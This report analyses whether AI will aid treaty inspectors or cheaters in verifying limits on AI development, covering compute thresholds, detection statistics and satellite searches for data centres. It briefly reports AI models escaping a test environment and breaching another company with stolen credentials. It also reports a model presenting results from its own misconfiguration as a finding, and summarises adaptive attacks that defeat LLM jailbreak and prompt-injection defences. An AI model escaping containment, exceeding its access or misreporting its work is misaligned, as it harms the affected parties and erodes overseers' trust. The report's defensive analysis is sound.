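# Will AI help treaty inspectors more than cheaters?

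## What inspectors must establish, and what AI adds on each side

Verification, in arms control, means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. In the best-known example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. Researchers such as Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, have begun to ask which of the agency's tools would work for artificial intelligence, because states may one day agree to limit how companies and governments build advanced AI. A state that holds back while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything, so a promise that nobody can check is of little use. The technology that such an agreement would restrict can help inspectors search images and records for violations, but it can also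 help violators hide them.

No agreement that limits AI development and provides for inspections appears to be in force in early December 2026. The United States and China have come closest to the subject. At a September summit, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, but Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Their public statements did not settle who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary told reporters, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*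 (2026). Neither government has explained how that will work, and nothing announced so far gives either side inspection rights.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want a neutral party to confirm that a slowdown is real. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures.

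### What an agreement might limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with specific numbers, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, so the limits they propose are strict. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

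The draft limits training, the process that builds or changes a model, and puts few limits on inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. It measures training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

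A second set of limits concerns chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to the chips), must be kept in a declared facility. States must register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Smaller sets of chips need no registration, as long as nobody networks or pools them into a larger cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

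Chip speeds indicate how large a cluster an inspector would be looking for. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. Sixteen of them at full speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a single unregistered cluster of that size is too slow to be much of a danger. To finish an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP in three months, a cheater needs about 130 H100s at full speed, or 260 at the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates. Those 260 chips would cost about $8 million at 2025 prices, which is very little for the industry. Other proposals target much larger operations that occupy thousands of chips for months, and inspectors' chances of success depend heavily on which target they have.

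Chips are a fair candidate for something inspectors could count, because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a scientific advisory board, argues that this concentration makes verification feasible because only a small number of players need to take part. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from an American think tank, holds instead that a compliant AI programme looks the same as a violating one and that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the quantity that navies once agreed to cap. That objection is stronger against FLOP, a measure of how much computation went into a model, because it is a poor guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues accept this, and cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run 27 times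 smaller could produce an equally capable model after three years. Partly for this reason, their draft restricts research into better algorithms, which would keep shrinking the runs that inspectors have to find.

### Completeness and correctness

Inspection usually starts from a declaration, a party's statement of its sites, chips and computing work. Inspectors must then establish the declaration's completeness (whether the party declared everything it should have) and its correctness (whether what it declared is true). For example, they would need to establish whether chips listed as answering customers' requests do only that.

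*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework and further splits each question in two. A country can make a false declaration, or it can truthfully declare something the rules forbid and hope nobody notices. It can also leave out work done on chips that inspectors know about, or chips at a site they have never heard of. Inspectors can investigate the first three problems at known sites. Ruling out the fourth is much harder, because they have to show that no such hidden site exists anywhere in a large country.

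A cheater needs only one way to evade detection, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification regime as about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch nine in ten false declarations but only two in ten hidden sites, a rational cheater would build a hidden site. They note one exception, in which a party commits several violations that are each too small to stand out but add up to a large one.

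### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence consists of signatures, which are measurable traces that an activity leaves, such as heat, power draw or a pattern of purchases. The main sources of evidence help answer different questions.

| Source | What it can show | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Completeness |
| Electricity data | Large loads that no declared site explains | Completeness |
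| Trade, company and financial records | Where chips went and who paid for them | Completeness |
| On-site measurement | What known chips are doing | Correctness, and unreported work at known sites |
| Declarations and operating records | Contradictions, within the records or with other evidence | Both |
| People | Hidden projects and false records | Both |

A state can look for a suspicious building without anyone's permission, but finding out what the computers inside are calculating nearly always takes cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods into three groups: national technical means, which are a state's own remote sources such as satellites and signals intelligence; methods that need the inspected state's permission; and methods that depend on rules about the hardware itself.

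For that reason, the two most thorough overviews of the field rely mainly on cooperative methods and combine several of them. Baker and colleagues, drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, describe six layers. The first uses security features built into the chips, which could log the chips' activity. Two more use devices outside the chips, one with taps that intercept data passing between chips and the other with sensors that record quantities such as power use. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Inspectors could answer all the questions with any one layer in its full form, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Satellite images and public information appear only as supplements.

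*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers similar ground with four kinds of technique: unilateral methods, on-chip mechanisms, off-chip mechanisms and personnel. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues think a whistleblower programme could be a complete layer, though its effectiveness is unclear, whereas Harack and colleagues consider personnel too unreliable to be the only means of verifying an agreement. They give unilateral methods a larger role, as the check on parties that leave sites out of their declarations.

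Both overviews analyze designs, and much of the equipment does not exist yet, but some pieces already work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research advances. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data without revealing the data to one another. The demonstration used confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips. Harack thinks the feature is good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

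### Two kinds of error

A detector is any rule or trained model that turns measurements, whatever their source, into an alarm or no alarm. It can fail by missing a real violation or by flagging an honest site. Suppose inspectors monitor power use at 200 data centres, four of which are secretly running forbidden training. The detector raises an alarm at three of the four, so its detection rate, the share of real violations it flags, is 75%. It also raises an alarm at 10 of the 196 honest sites, so its false alarm rate is about 5%. Making the detector more sensitive will usually raise both rates. The number of alarms that deserve an inspector's time also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are.

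### What AI offers an inspector

AI gives inspectors the capacity to read everything they receive. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would receive an updated chip register from every party each quarter, two weeks' notice of every planned chip transfer, and the complete training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Human staff could at best sample that material. Software could go through all of it, compare it with satellite images, electricity loads and customs filings, and repeat the analysis on stored data when better methods arrive. AI might also ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents could perhaps test a rival's model inside a sealed computer cluster that releases little more than a verdict, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. But nobody can yet read a large AI model line by line,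 as both sides can with ordinary inspection code before it is used, so each side would have to trust an inspector whose workings it cannot fully examine.

### What AI offers a cheater

Inspectors can catch a false declaration when it contradicts other evidence, and AI makes it easier to keep a false story consistent across thousands of invoices, logs and maintenance records. It could also reduce the number of people who know the secret and might reveal it. AI can produce fake images and documents, help make forbidden computing resemble permitted work, and test a disguise against a copy of the detector before the cheater relies on it. Harack wants parts of the inspectors' tests to stay secret partly to prevent such rehearsals. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool verification checks as an open problem. If AI also speeds up the search for better algorithms, a cheater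 needs fewer chips, and a smaller site leaves fainter signatures.

AI that is good at breaking into computers could help either inspectors or cheaters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and, as Nolan reported, used stolen credentials and software flaws to breach the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without outside help. Monitoring devices are computers, so a cheater would have good reason to attack them. The cheater's own records are also kept on computers, which foreign intelligence services could reach.

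### When the balance favours detection

In this report, the balance favours detection when inspectors can find a violation large enough to matter, early enough to act on it, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Better tools for inspectors do not guarantee this, because disguising violations may become easier faster than the tools improve.

Using more chips gives inspectors less time to catch a cheater. The illegal run worked out above takes three months on 260 H100s, but would take nine days on 2,600. Inspectors who need a month to follow up an alarm would then arrive after the model was trained. The larger site should be easier to spot, but inspectors would have to spot it while it was being built or while the chips were being shipped there.

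How many false alarms a regime can tolerate depends on the response each one triggers. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification through focused investigations to temporary shutdowns of computing clusters and partial penalties. A regime can tolerate hundreds of mistaken requests for clarification a year, but far fewer mistaken demands to enter a rival's data centre. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, such challenge inspections need the approval of a council whose first two members are the United States and China.

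## What decides whether better detection or better disguise wins

Violations will probably be rare, in which case most alarms from even an accurate detector will be false. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000,000 sites, 10 of which secretly contain forbidden computing, with a detector that flags 99% of violating sites and 1% of compliant ones. It will flag about 10 violating sites and about 10,000 compliant ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

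Such a detector is still worth having. Inspectors who visit 500 sites a year, picked at random from the full million, have a 0.5% chance of reaching a hidden one. Picking from the flagged sites instead raises the chance to about 40%. A perfect detection rate would barely improve on that, because the detector already flags nearly every hidden site. Doubling the number of visits would help as much as halving the false alarm rate, since either would raise the chance to about 65%.

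Inspection capacity is also hard to expand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today but too labour-intensive to scale well. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) uses the US workplace safety agency's roughly 30,000 inspections a year as a yardstick for the search for hidden AI chips. Traveller screening faces the same limit. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 manual checks a day are needed across the European Union, given a false positive rate of 12.7% in air travel.

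A cheap second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, designs a two-stage search for nuclear warheads among 7,852 Starlink satellites. The first test fires a photon beam at a satellite and looks for the neutrons that a warhead would give off. Its false alarm rate is one in a thousand, so at most about 10 honest satellites would need a second, closer examination. In the example of the million sites, a second test with the same error rates as the first would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 and still catch nearly all the hidden sites. That holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. For example, a cold store that runs day and night could resemble a data centre in both power meter readings and thermal images.

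Monitoring more indicators can make inspectors' work harder. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that as the number of monitored attributes grows, innocent cases match more suspicious criteria by chance. If inspectors watch 20 unrelated indicators, each of which flags 1% of honest sites, and treat any flag as an alarm, 18% of honest sites will raise one. Requiring two flags cuts that to about 1.7%, but a cheater can then leave one trace unhidden without raising an alarm. AI probably helps inspectors most after the alarms are raised, by reading the records behind thousands of them and clearing those with an ordinary explanation.

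A proposal from Uppsala University in AMC Insights (2026) would have computing anomalies trigger inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a great-power patron. This would remove the political obstacle, but it would also send inspectors out on every false alarm, because nobody would filter the alarms first.

### Many sites, many chances to be caught

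A cheater who spreads the work over many small sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors have a probability p of finding each site, independent of whether they find the others, they miss all n sites with probability (1 − p)^n and find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 sites and a 3% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

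Parshall applies this reasoning to a cheater who splits a training run of 10^26 FLOP among sites of 16 chips each and wants to finish within two years. The cheater needs about 130 sites, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business, and the United States has roughly 235,000 places that could host one. With fewer than 3,000 random visits a year, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within the two years, even though they would see little more than 2% of the candidates. A run a tenth of that size needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

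Those figures assume that an inspector never overlooks the chips. Huber allows for mistakes by multiplying the share of sites inspected by the probability that an inspector recognises a violation. Inspecting 10% of the satellites with a test that detects a warhead nine times in ten gives p = 0.09, and a state that hides five warheads then runs a 37% risk of discovery. Huber suggests that this may be enough to deter. Parshall cites a rule from the literature on inspection that a rational party cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). By that rule, a 37% risk deters only when the penalty is at least 1.7 times the gain, and a government that expected a decisive lead from advanced AI might not see any penalty as that large.

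By the same formula, splitting the work among more sites helps the cheater only when the chance of finding a site falls faster than its size. Suppose the cheater in the first example replaces the 100 sites with 200 that are half the size. If each new site is half as likely to be found, at 1.5%, the overall risk of detection stays at 95%. If each is only a quarter as likely to be found, the risk drops to 78%.

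The chances of finding each site are not independent if the sites share a weakness or a strength. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a common disguise works perfectly everywhere, and that each site has a 3.75% chance of being found if the disguise fails. The average is still 3% per site, but the chance of finding at least one of the 100 falls to 78%, and adding sites can never raise it above 80%. Random visits guard against this because an inspector who walks into the right room can find the site without the signature that the disguise suppresses. But a cheating government can put all its sites where inspectors may not go, such as military bases. Parshall's calculation covers an easier problem, in which a government searches its own territory and trusts its own meters.

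The same caution applies to combining methods. If six layers of detection each caught a violation half the time and failed independently, together they would catch 98% of violations. Baker and colleagues call the six layers they describe "largely independent", but whistleblower programmes and staff interviews both depend on how loyal the people who know the secret are, so a small, loyal team could defeat both.

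### Who moves last

Repeated chances can help a cheater too. Suppose a disguise has a 10% chance of passing a particular detector. A cheater who owns a copy of the detector can try 20 different disguises in private, and has an 88% chance that at least one will pass. The detector is just as accurate as before, but its published accuracy applies to disguises chosen without knowledge of it.

Research on language models offers the best recent evidence of how much this matters. Developers add defences to their models to block requests for harmful material, or to stop hidden instructions in a web page from taking over an AI agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 well-known defences against attackers who adapted to each design, and the attackers broke all of them fully or substantially. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time,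 and that Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight other defences more than half the time. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that blocked nearly all attempts from a fixed attack let through about one in three once the attacker could learn from its refusals.

The adaptive attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) did not need unusual access. They knew how the defence worked but could not see the model's internal numbers, and they had at most 10 rounds of queries. The test follows an old principle of cryptography, that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design.

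Treaty cheaters are in a weaker position than these attackers in one respect. Someone attacking a chatbot sees at once whether an attempt worked and loses little if it fails, whereas a state that tries a disguise on real inspectors may not learn whether it works until they arrive. The laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a treaty cheater would succeed. They do show that a detector's good score against old disguises is weak evidence that it will catch new ones, and that inspectors should try to keep cheaters from testing disguises in advance.

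Retraining the detector after each evasion reduces the cheater's advantage, since a disguise that worked last year may fail this year. But inspectors learn only from the evasions they discover. The successful ones stay in the records as examples of honest behaviour, and a detector retrained on those records may learn to accept them. Inspectors therefore need their own teams to invent disguises. They also need to deploy new detectors quickly, which inspection agencies have often struggled to do. Retesting stored measurements helps too, because a disguise then has to fool detectors that did not exist when the cheater designed it.

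### Costs that a disguise cannot remove

*Beyond Pattern Matching* concludes that lasting defences tend to rely on properties an attacker cannot easily change. Computing has several, such as the fact that chips use electricity and turn it into heat, whatever the software records. Parshall estimates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. A cheater can imitate a business that closes at night by running the chips only half the time, but then gets half the computing or needs twice as many chips and sites.

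Hidden sites also need people, because AI can plan maintenance but somebody still has to replace broken parts. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need hands-on work from a technician about once a year, so 130 sites would occupy one or two people full time. Electricians and internet providers might also notice the equipment.

The negotiations over nuclear testing show how such costs enter the argument. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the method was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the construction work and the other signatures the evader would produce. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made evasion easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out. Showing that a disguise is possible therefore means little until someone has worked out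 what it costs and what new traces it leaves.

Physical limits also change as hardware becomes more efficient. By Parshall's figures, one recent liquid-cooled Nvidia system needs roughly half the power of an H100 server for the same computing capacity. Inspectors can tell from a power reading how much equipment is running, but not whether its work is permitted. Evidence on deliberate concealment is limited. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) base their claim that outsiders can detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents on a single analysis, and they list active concealment among the questions they did not investigate enough.

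### Learning from few examples

Spam filters improve because people report millions of unwanted messages, but nobody has a comparable collection of secret AI training runs. Even under a treaty, there might be only a handful of proven cases, too few to measure a detector's accuracy, let alone train one. If a detector caught all of 10 known violations, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Demonstrating a 99% rate would take about 300 cases without a miss, and those cases would have to resemble what future cheaters will do.

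Inspectors can stage violations to fill the gap, but staged cases contain only the tricks their designers thought of. The alternative is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag everything else. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a study of systems that look for intruders on computer networks, computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to those it has seen than at picking out something new and harmful. Normal network traffic is so varied that an unusual event is seldom an attack, and no list of normal behaviour is complete.

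A treaty can supply the complete list that ordinary networks lack. Under the chip register that Scher and colleagues propose, a large cluster missing from the list is a violation whatever it is doing, so inspectors can recognise it without examples of earlier cheating. An agreement could do the same inside a data centre by requiring operators to declare each large job. An unexplained electricity load is much harder to judge, because nobody can list every innocent reason for using electricity.

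A complete list forces a cheater to make forbidden work look like an entry on it. It also gives the inspected party influence over the detector. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that arms inspectors usually get part of their baseline from the other side's disclosures. A state that plans to cheat could declare unusually varied activity from the start, so that later violations fall within the normal range.

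### When better monitoring is unwelcome

Registers, sensors and additional visits all require the inspected state to reveal more about itself. Vaynman explains that it may refuse because information that proves compliance can also expose military weaknesses. A state will sign only if the agreement reveals enough to catch cheating but leaves enough hidden to protect its position against rivals. Satellites largely avoid this problem because they photograph a country whether or not it has signed an agreement. Inside a facility, much depends on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that limit to the other side. For example, the host can fix the view and resolution of a mounted camera, but it cannot stop a human inspector from looking at something else.

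AI does badly on this measure. A state that wanted to prove what its analysis software could and could not infer would have to reveal how the software worked, and perhaps how advanced its military AI was. The inspected state could no longer tell which harmless-looking details were safe to release. Vaynman grants that AI makes monitoring from outside more effective, but judges that overall it makes agreements less likely. The worry is more serious now because today's models can infer far more from scattered records than those of 2021 could.

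Daley argues that the problem makes itself worse. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is, especially once a rival's AI combines them with satellite images and hiring data. A state that fears this restricts what it shares, so the other side becomes less certain and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. The state must also consider what future systems could extract from stored data. How much uncertainty to accept then becomes a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

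Narrow measurements can break the cycle of better detection and better disguise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons from the warheads, with little disruption to the missile forces.

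Cryptographers aim for something similar with zero-knowledge checks, which let one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) argues that a checker of AI systems should accept true claims with high probability, almost never accept false ones, and learn nothing confidential. It also cites proven limits on how quickly anyone can check certain computations, even with no secrets to protect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both sides could trust to record the traffic in and out of a computing cluster for later checks. So far it is a schematic design. Daley mentions tests that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that they do not show the method would work across a whole verification regime against a hostile state.

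Vaynman suggests that rivals develop inspection tools together, so that each knows what the tools can see. That would reassure an honest state, but it would also let a dishonest one practise evading its own copy of the detector. The danger is smaller for an instrument that measures something hard to alter, such as neutrons or total power, because knowing how it works does not make it much easier to fool. An AI model that assesses computing work from dozens of faint cues poses a harder problem. If inspectors disclose the model, cheaters can practise against it, and if they keep it secret, the inspected state cannot tell what else they are learning from it.

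## Satellite images: automated search, camouflage and faked pictures

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. It can cover more ground than dozens of football fields, it needs an electrical substation, and it usually has rows of cooling machines beside the buildings or on their roofs. Anyone can buy satellite images of it, but they show almost nothing of what the computers inside are doing, so they mainly help inspectors find undeclared sites.

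### From a rumour to a confirmed site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of such a search. It explains how the research organisation compiles its catalogue of the world's largest AI data centres. Epoch's staff usually start by collecting candidates from company announcements, news stories, social media and older databases. If these name only a town or county, the staff look through free images of the area. For example, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land there, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

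Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres across. Cleared ground and new roofs show up at that scale, but equipment does not. A cooling fan 5.5 metres across, the size Epoch measured at a Google site in Omaha, is smaller than one of these pixels, but about 18 pixels wide in a commercial picture with 30-centimetre pixels. Commercial pictures cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one set of pictures of the whole country would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price. It makes sense to use the free images first and buy detailed ones only of promising places.

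In detailed satellite images, analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building. The substation looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables, although in China and the Gulf it may be inside its own building. A warehouse can be just as large, but it tends to have lorries and loading bays around its edges.

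Pictures taken over months also show how far construction has got. Builders usually clear the site, lay the foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and cladding, and then install the cooling equipment and substation. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of servers will stand.

Ordinary pictures seldom show whether a finished building is running, but its heat does. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet in operation. Satellites can now detect this kind of heat too. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, fine enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site mines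 bitcoin, which heats a building in much the same way as AI does. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, so their published examples are likely to be successes.

Permits often provide the confirmation. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of generators. Permits can also be used to check estimates made from pictures. Epoch uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and from that estimates how much power the computers use and how many chips there are. For one building in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two fans each, Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 237 megawatts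 of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

Most estimates are rougher than that. Epoch expects its figure for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It tuned its cooling model partly on the same data it used to check the model, so errors may be larger at unfamiliar sites. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic. Even routine errors make pictures a poor way to check how many chips a known building contains. At a declared 100-megawatt site, a 40% error is 40 megawatts, enough to run about 40,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

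### Where pictures and company statements disagreed

The Federation of American Scientists tried the method on two known sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but said in April 2025 that the initial phase would be complete in December 2026.

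The other site was Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Local authorities had permitted 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from a specially hired plane showed 35 by April 2025. The study argues that satellite images could also have exposed the violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12, and by then xAI was allowed to keep 15 permanently. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

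These are good examples of using pictures to refute a statement about a known place. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could find an unknown one, because the analysts knew where to look and neither company was hiding a building. According to the study itself, such images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. The study's author also worked on Epoch's catalogue, so the two sources are not independent support for the method.

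### What AI does in the search

In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the sites Epoch had found earlier, when searching only for large ones, held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. On December 3, 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a new chip counts for more than an old one in the second. By either measure, a great deal of AI computing is missing from the catalogue, although probably few of its owners are hiding it.

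AI already does much of the document research for this catalogue. Epoch's staff use it to find and search local permit databases and to dig out company documents. People still do most of the work of examining the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual", because it would need many labelled examples and data centres are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings.

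AI can search the whole world for objects with a more distinctive shape. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped commercial solar installations and onshore wind turbines from high-resolution images taken in 2024, and dated their construction as far back as 2017. It took training labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, and used a second model to remove false positives. The paper notes that filtering out such errors takes a lot of labour. Labelling also takes a lot of labour. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) describes a project in which Amnesty International and the company Element AI used 28,600 volunteers to help build tools for analysing images of the conflict in Darfur.

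AI is more useful once somebody has supplied a location. Epoch tests models on its own employees' tasks and grades the results against the standard it would apply to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Inspectors with thousands of candidate sites could therefore use AI to give each one a competent first look.

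Inspectors would still have to check the AI's results. In the October round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. An AI analyst could make the same kind of mistake with a cloudy picture or a missing permit, and report that a site has no computing when it only lacks the data to tell.

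### Why small sites blend in

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Its main evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With so few cases, a classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. *How to Catch a GPU* also gives no false alarm rate for the classifier, so inspectors could not tell how many innocent buildings they would have to visit.

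Published error rates are also scarce for detectors of nuclear and missile sites, although this work is older. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) presents a neural network for recognising nuclear facilities and ways of explaining its decisions. It also mentions a 2021 project in which machine learning helped analysts identify a possible centrifuge assembly plant under construction in Iran. One such find does not show how many sites the software missed or how many harmless buildings it flagged.

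The physical argument for a limit somewhere near 10 megawatts is stronger than the test. The argument depends on cooling, the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

| Site size | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
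| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Only about 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so an array of them beside a much smaller building stands out. Central chillers are also on only 3% of commercial buildings, but the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, which leaves about 180,000 candidates. Packaged air-conditioning units, the kind that would cool the smallest sites, are on 43% of buildings, so even better software cannot use them to distinguish those sites.

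By Parshall's figures, the illegal run on 260 H100s worked out earlier would draw about 0.4 megawatts, far below this limit. Even Parshall's two-year run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 2,100 H100s, which would draw 3.4 megawatts. A cheater could therefore put all of them in one building and stay below 10 megawatts. A site of 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, by contrast, would finish 10^26 FLOP in under eight months and 10^24 in little more than two days.

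Satellites are therefore much better suited to verifying a limit on the very largest projects than a ban on every run above 10^24 FLOP. The largest site in Epoch's catalogue draws over 1,000 megawatts, a hundred times the estimated limit of reliable detection. But that margin will shrink as algorithms improve. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, work that needs a 90-megawatt site today would need only 10 megawatts in two years.

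### Disguising a building

A cheater who needs a large site could put it inside an existing factory, build it underground or cover the visible equipment. The site would still give off heat in all three cases. Furnaces in a factory could be an innocent explanation for both the heat and the substation. An underground site has no such explanation unless something above it also gives off heat, and digging it produces spoil and traffic that satellites can photograph. Costs will vary widely by location, but a converted factory is probably the cheapest of the three.

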